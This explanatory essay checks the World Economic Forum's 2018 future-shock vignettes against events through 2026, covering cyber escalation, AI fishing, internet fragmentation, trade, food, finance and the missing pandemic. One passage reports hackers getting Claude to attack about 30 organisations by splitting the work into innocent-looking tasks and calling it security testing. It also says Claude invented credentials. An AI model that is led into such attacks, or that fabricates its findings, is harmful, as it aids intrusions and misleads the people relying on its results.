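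Erica and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), explain why uncertainty around cyberattacks may even help prevent escalation. When a government can plausibly deny an attack, its rival can more easily choose not to retaliate, and secrecy gives both sides time to calm down. Governments also have a reason to hold back, because a destructive attack may reveal access to an enemy network that is valuable for spying. The Lonergans make an exception for operations that involve nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders.

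### Deadlier attacks and real crises

Much of this evidence comes from peacetime or from people who knew that nobody had really died. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber tools relieve pressure in calm periods but can add to it in an acute crisis, because each side then has more reason to fear a surprise attack. Katherine Hasty likewise argued in an essay for the Atlantic Council that whether cyber operations are escalatory or de-escalatory depends on the confrontation around them.

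Deaths could also change public opinion. In research by Leal and Musgrave described in The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), people chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and demanded the most drastic responses when large numbers of people died. Billions of dollars in economic damage drew about the same response as several deaths. Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, did not give violent cyberattacks or attacks on nuclear command systems a fixed place on her ladder of escalation, because there is so little precedent for how states would treat them.

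Spying creates a further problem, because a break-in that lets a state read a network often lets it sabotage that network later. A state that finds an intruder during a crisis may therefore assume an attack is coming and strike first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines this risk between the United States and China. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. The United States responded by issuing public warnings and removing malware, but it was not in a military crisis with China at the time.

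Schneider's later work reverses the vignette's reasoning. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame about cyber and nuclear weapons that she helped run with 580 players. In a podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), she said she had been baffled to find that uncertainty about cyberattacks made players in her games anxious and slow, and so more restrained. Giving players their own cyber capabilities often had the opposite effect and made them more confident. Based on the evidence, she considers the most likely path to nuclear use to be deliberate escalation, in which a state decides that using nuclear weapons serves its aims. If she is right, the Forum worried too much about confused governments and not enough about those that expect to gain by escalating.

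The vignette's remedies do not include deterrence, which may work better than many experts assumed. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on Tantalus, a game played 394 times by 1,090 people. Players chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change their minds before acting. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones, yet players issued far fewer threats against cyberattacks. The game tests threats made in advance, so it does not show how a government should respond when it cannot tell who attacked it.

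### AI enters state hacking

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. The hackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as secret, so the operators still had to check its results.

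This was espionage, so it did not test the vignette's trigger, but it is relevant to the speed of attacks. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first computer they broke into to another, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest case took 27 seconds. AI is only one possible reason, but defenders who face attacks at that pace have an incentive to automate their responses too. An automated defence that shuts out an intruder is fairly harmless, but one that attacks the apparent source would recreate the Forum's mistaken retaliation, even if nobody acted in anger.

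AI could make cyberattacks easier or harder to attribute. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, and it mapped the operation in about ten days, so attacks that use a hosted AI model may leave records that older hacking tools did not. Attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines leave no such records with a provider. Booth and Reddie also expect AI tools to let more people carry out cyberattacks, which would give investigators more suspects.

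Attribution remained difficult in 2026 even without AI. In December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, but caused no blackout. The security firm ESET linked the operation to Russian military intelligence, while Poland's national response team pointed to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service. Both attributions implicated Russia, which was probably enough for Poland's purposes.

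AI is also changing the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. Schneider told the Texas National Security Review podcast that machine learning can combine data from many sensors, so a country no longer depends on a few satellites. But many of those sensors also serve conventional forces or civilians, and the data goes to a few processing centres. If a state disabled one of those centres to win a conventional battle, its enemy could think that a nuclear strike was on the way.

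### The rules since 2018

The Forum's summary line about a "lack of agreed protocols" was already a little out of date in January 2018. In 2015, a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China had agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, should consider all relevant information before blaming anyone, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. On 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut the power in western Ukraine, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The Forum's line was therefore wrong if it meant that no rules existed, though breaking a norm carried no set penalty, and a successor group had failed to agree on a report in 2017.

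Enforcement is still the weak point. At Davos a year after the cyberwar panel, experts quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Experts* (2019) said that attributing attacks was vital but that consequences had to follow. They hoped that India and the United States would join the Paris Call of November 2018, a voluntary declaration by governments, companies and civil society groups. The United States joined in 2021, but Smith's binding convention has not come about.

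The UN's open-ended working group, in which every member state could take part, adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report reaffirmed the 11 existing norms and added none. It also created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, with an organisational meeting due by March 2026, yearly plenary sessions and a review every five years. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty, while the United States and most European governments prefer to apply existing international law. The working group's most practical product may be a directory of national contacts, running since May 2024, which lets a government under attack ask another government what is happening before retaliating.

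No treaty bans any class of cyberweapon. Cyberweapons are harder for inspectors to count than missiles because they are code that anyone can copy and hide, and companies use the same tools to test their own defences. States also have a reason to keep their cyber capabilities secret, since, as Booth and Reddie point out, revealing one invites others to fix the flaw it relies on. Efforts to limit the spread of cyberweapons have gone a little further. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, has covered some software used for intrusion. In 2025 a group of governments led by Britain and France backed a voluntary code on the trade in commercial hacking tools.

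## The other eight shocks and what happened

Two of the remaining vignettes, "Precision Extinction" and "Walled Off", are about technology. The other six cover food, trade, finance, democracy, disputed borders and enhancement drugs.

### "Precision Extinction": drone ships and fish

In this vignette, AI-piloted drone ships automate illegal fishing and wipe out much of the world's fish, particularly in international waters, where oversight is weaker. The World Economic Forum used it to illustrate a wider danger, that "huge short-term incentives" could lead people to use new technology in ways that do irreversible damage. It expected harm to marine ecosystems and fishing communities, and a glut of illegal fish that might disrupt food markets. A country might also retaliate if drones entered its waters with another state's apparent approval. The Forum suggested using genetic markers to trace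 fish through the supply chain, monitoring vessels more closely and creating new international rules.

A textbook model of a fishery shows how automation could worsen overfishing. A boat catches roughly a fixed share *q* of the stock *x* each day, so at a price *p* per tonne it earns *pqx*. If a day at sea costs *c*, fishing stops being profitable once the stock has fallen to *c*/(*pq*), and boats leave the remaining fish because they are too expensive to find. Crewless ships would lower *c*, and better fish-finding raises *q*. If *c* halved and *q* doubled, fleets could profitably fish the stock down to a quarter of the old limit. The model understates the danger to species that swim in dense schools, because they stay easy to catch even when few are left.

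The World Economic Forum also held a Davos session on the idea, "Future Shocks: Rogue Technology", on 25 January 2018, the day before the cyberwar panel. The Forum developed the session with *Wired* and widened the subject to include biotechnology. Most of the speakers talked mainly about how technology could help. According to SynBioBeta's *Future Shock*, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Peter Thomson, the UN's special envoy for the ocean, imagined using satellites to watch the high seas and AI to pick out illegal boats. Verdict quotes a prediction from the panel that "we're going to know where every fishing boat is in the world". The roboticist Mary Cummings pointed out that conservationists use drones to track elephants, but poachers buy drones too. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, came closest to the problem of irreversible damage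 when he said he wanted scientists to build an off switch into engineered organisms before releasing them.

No fleet of fishing drones has appeared. Uncrewed boats do research and surveillance but do not catch fish, according to Gee's *Nelson business aims to build first crew-free commercial fishing boats*. The New Zealand business, Maidenfleet, hopes to have vessels on the water in three to five years. Its chief executive, Dan Burrows, says that features for people take up as much as half the space on a fishing boat, so crewless boats could be smaller and cheaper. Philip Solaris, who runs another New Zealand robotics company, told Gee that he had refused requests for systems "to better strip the seas of fish". He also said that keeping an uncrewed boat working at sea for long periods is hard, and this difficulty may have protected fish more than ethical objections have.

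Automation has gone further in finding fish than in catching them. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF has tested autonomous vehicles that help crews locate Calanus, a small crustacean used in health supplements and fish feed. FiskerForum describes a drone under development that would scout for tuna. Such tools raise *q* even when people still steer the ship.

AI has meanwhile become useful against illegal fishing. Crews can switch off the transponders that public tracking relies on, but satellite radar still detects their ships, and AI can identify which ones are fishing vessels. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* describes a study by Jennifer Raynor and colleagues of 1,380 protected areas that ban industrial fishing. In the 455 areas with the most frequent images, they found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000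 square kilometres. Transponder data missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected.

Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas (*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, 2025). This conflicts less with Raynor's result than it seems to, because many protected areas allow fishing and Raynor's team studied only those that ban it. But Seguin and colleagues also found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its official category. Sara Orofino, one of Raynor's co-authors, likewise cautioned that governments may have put strict reserves where few industrial boats wanted to fish.

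Detection sometimes leads to action. In July 2026 a patrol boat off Gabon intercepted three unlicensed trawlers in a marine reserve after analysts at the non-profit Global Fishing Watch used satellite data to work out where to look, according to allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026). The organisation helped bring about more than 400 actions against vessels in 2025, according to its *In landmark year for ocean transparency*. Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership in September with the research institute Ai2 to use AI agents in ocean monitoring. Writing in allAfrica, the aerospace engineer Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba estimated that a satellite system for the waters off Somalia and Kenya would cost about $347 million over five years, and concluded that cost was not the obstacle. Enforcement still requires people to board the ships and take the owners to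 court.

Fish stocks are in poor shape but have not collapsed. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6% of the stocks assessed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) were classed as overfished. The wild catch was 92 million tonnes in 2024, within its range since the late 1980s, although a steady catch can hide decline if fleets move from depleted stocks to new ones. Manuel Barange, the FAO's fisheries director, told Mongabay that poor management was a bigger problem than illegal fishing. So short-term incentives are doing damage, but through ordinary boats that often have a licence.

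### "Walled Off": an internet in pieces

In "Walled Off", the World Economic Forum thought damaging cross-border cyberattacks were the most likely trigger for governments to split up the internet. It listed five other drivers: protectionism, diverging regulation, censorship and repression, worsening political debate, and governments' loss of power to online companies. It expected a split to bring resistance, illegal workarounds, slower technological progress and more human rights abuses. Computer Weekly's *Disintegration of the internet could create economic turmoil* (2018) led with this vignette and added a ten-year horizon that is not in the original.

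Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019. It requires internet providers to install equipment that lets the state regulator filter, slow or reroute traffic, and it creates a national version of the domain name system, the internet's address book. Its sponsors said it would protect Russia if foreign powers tried to cut the country off, and cited the American cyber strategy of 2018. The official reason was security, much as the Forum had imagined, but the state has mainly used its powers for censorship. The regulator slowed Twitter in 2021 and blocked Facebook and Instagram soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links widespread Russian shutdowns in 2025 to alleged drone threats and major political events.

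Shutdowns have become common elsewhere too. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* reports that only 28 countries had one in 2016, and that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. Iran had the most extreme case. VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a summary of the report of that name by the democracy group Freedom House, describes a near-total 20-day shutdown during protests in January 2026. A nationwide blackout of about 88 days began after American and Israeli strikes started in late February.

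Governments usually cut internet access during protests, elections and crises, according to a UNESCO statement reported by UN Geneva (2026). So the main causes have been repression and war, rather than the cyberattacks that the Forum put first. Economic and security rivalry has added other barriers. India, for example, banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020 after a deadly border clash. The illegal workarounds have also appeared, including satellite internet terminals smuggled into Iran.

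Access to content on the internet has become more divided since 2018, but the underlying network has largely stayed unified. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report Freedom House's finding that internet freedom fell for a 16th consecutive year and that only 9.1% of users live in countries it rates "free". Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) attributes new barriers to governments across the ideological spectrum. Freedom House's figures measure users' rights more than technical separation. Even countries that censor heavily still mostly use the same addresses and protocols as everyone else.

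### Trade, food and finance

The trigger for "The Death of Trade" came as early as 2018, when the United States put tariffs on steel, aluminium and about $250 billion worth of Chinese goods, and China retaliated. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, and American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods briefly passed 100%. The US Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs in February 2026, and Trump replaced them with a temporary global tariff under another law. The World Economic Forum had warned in 2018 that the World Trade Organization's appeals body could stop working in 2019. It did so that December, because it had too few members left to hear a case. Governments now bring about a third as many disputes to the World Trade Organization as before, according to the Forum.

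But retaliation did not spread as the vignette describes. Most governments negotiated with Washington in 2025 instead of hitting back, and world trade still grew that year. The vignette has trade disputes leading to "gunboat diplomacy", but in January 2026 the territorial dispute came first, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to get his way over Greenland. He dropped the threat within days.

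"Grim Reaping" is about harvests failing in several regions at once. The FAO's food price index reached a record in March 2022, about 60% above its average for 2014–2016. The main new cause was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which kept harvested grain from leaving Ukrainian ports and raised the price of fuel and fertiliser. The American maize harvest fell by about 9% that year, but China's was its largest up to then, so the two did not fail together, which the 2018 report put at one in twenty per decade. This is only weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. At that rate, the chance of no double failure in the eight harvests from 2018 to 2025 is 0.95^0.8, or 96%. If the true risk were four times as high, that chance would still be 84%.

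Two financial scares resembled the opening of "Into the Abyss", but the authorities contained both with the kind of measures that fail in the vignette. American shares lost about a third of their value between 19 February and 23 March 2020, and even US government bonds became hard to trade. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and bought huge quantities of bonds, and shares had reached a new record by August. In March 2023 a run brought down Silicon Valley Bank, and Signature Bank failed two days later. US authorities guaranteed all deposits at both banks, and the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse.

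### Democracy, borders and enhancement drugs

"Democracy Buckles" imagines an evenly divided country in which politics becomes a winner-takes-all contest and then turns violent. On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election. Congress reconvened that evening and confirmed it, and no spiral of violence followed. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and banned political activity. Parliament voted against the decree within three hours, and he lifted it after about six. Yoon lost office the following April. The vignette also includes a state of emergency, but it follows street violence, whereas Yoon acted during a deadlock with parliament. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) finds that global freedom declined for the 20th year running in 2025. That decline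 is slow and began long before 2018, so it is weak evidence for a sudden breakdown.

"Identity Geopolitics" comes closest to what happened. Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a six-week war in 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. Azerbaijan took the rest of it in September 2023, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, almost the whole population, fled. In February 2022 Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as states and invaded three days later. Both conflicts drew in outside powers, as the vignette describes, but both had begun years before 2018, and neither set off a chain of separatist wars in neighbouring countries.

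Nothing like "Inequality Ingested" has happened so far. The best-known "smart drugs" do not seem to give healthy people much of an advantage. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 volunteers tried to solve packing puzzles after taking one of three such drugs or a placebo. The drugs made them work harder but less effectively. Some companies now sell genetic screening of embryos for traits that include predicted intelligence, but any children born as a result are too young to have affected inequality.

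In the table, "partly" means that something similar happened on a smaller scale or by another route.

| Vignette | Trigger | Spread | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Reaping | No | Partly: war blocked exports | Partly: record prices |
| The Death of Trade | Yes | Partly: few countries retaliated | Partly: disruption, but trade grew |
| Democracy Buckles | Yes | No | Partly: six hours of martial law |
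| Precision Extinction | No | No | No |
| Into the Abyss | Yes | No: central banks and governments contained it | No |
| Inequality Ingested | No | No | No |
| Identity Geopolitics | Yes | Partly: outside powers, no domino effect | Yes: wars between states |
| Walled Off | Partly: mostly repression and war | Partly: more countries, one network | Partly: workarounds and blackouts |

### The missing pandemic

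None of the ten vignettes is about a pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, a little over two years after the report came out. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021.

The survey in the same report ranked infectious disease tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The World Economic Forum's earlier rankings suggest that concern rose and fell with the news coverage. Infectious disease ranked second for impact in the 2015 edition, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and was out of the top five a year later.

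The Forum never explained why it left out a pandemic. Its staff may have thought the subject too familiar for a series meant to surprise readers, though they included food crises and cyberattacks, which both ranked higher for impact. The Forum had expertise and a precedent to draw on, since the Geneva workshop included the vaccine alliance Gavi and the 2007 edition had contained a pandemic scenario. The 2019 set had no pandemic either.

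COVID-19 produced some of the effects in the vignettes, but in a different order. In "Into the Abyss", the financial system fails and supply chains break down as a result. In 2020, illness and lockdowns closed factories and shops, and fear of the losses caused a market panic.

### Why partial matches are easy to find

"Walled Off" names six possible triggers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 20% chance of occurring somewhere within eight years. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If the trouble then has a 30% chance of spreading by the described route, and then a 30% chance of causing the described harm, the chance of the whole scenario is only about 7%. A reader who counts any trigger as a successful prediction would therefore probably find one, even if the Forum's account of how the shock unfolds is wrong.

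"Democracy Buckles" would come true in "one or more" mature democracies, so unrest in any of several dozen countries could count. Past frequency also helps in judging such matches. Food prices had already spiked in 2007–2008 and again in 2010–2011, so another spike within a few years was likely.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people looking for matches already know the famous events and can stretch a vignette to cover them. For example, "Inequality Ingested" is about drugs that widen inequality by making their users more productive. Someone could match it to weight-loss injections such as Wegovy, because they are expensive, some people take them for their looks, and there is a black market in copies. But nobody has shown that these injections widen inequality in this way. A fairer test would start with a list of the largest shocks since 2018, drawn up by someone who had never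 read the vignettes. COVID-19 would be at or near the top.
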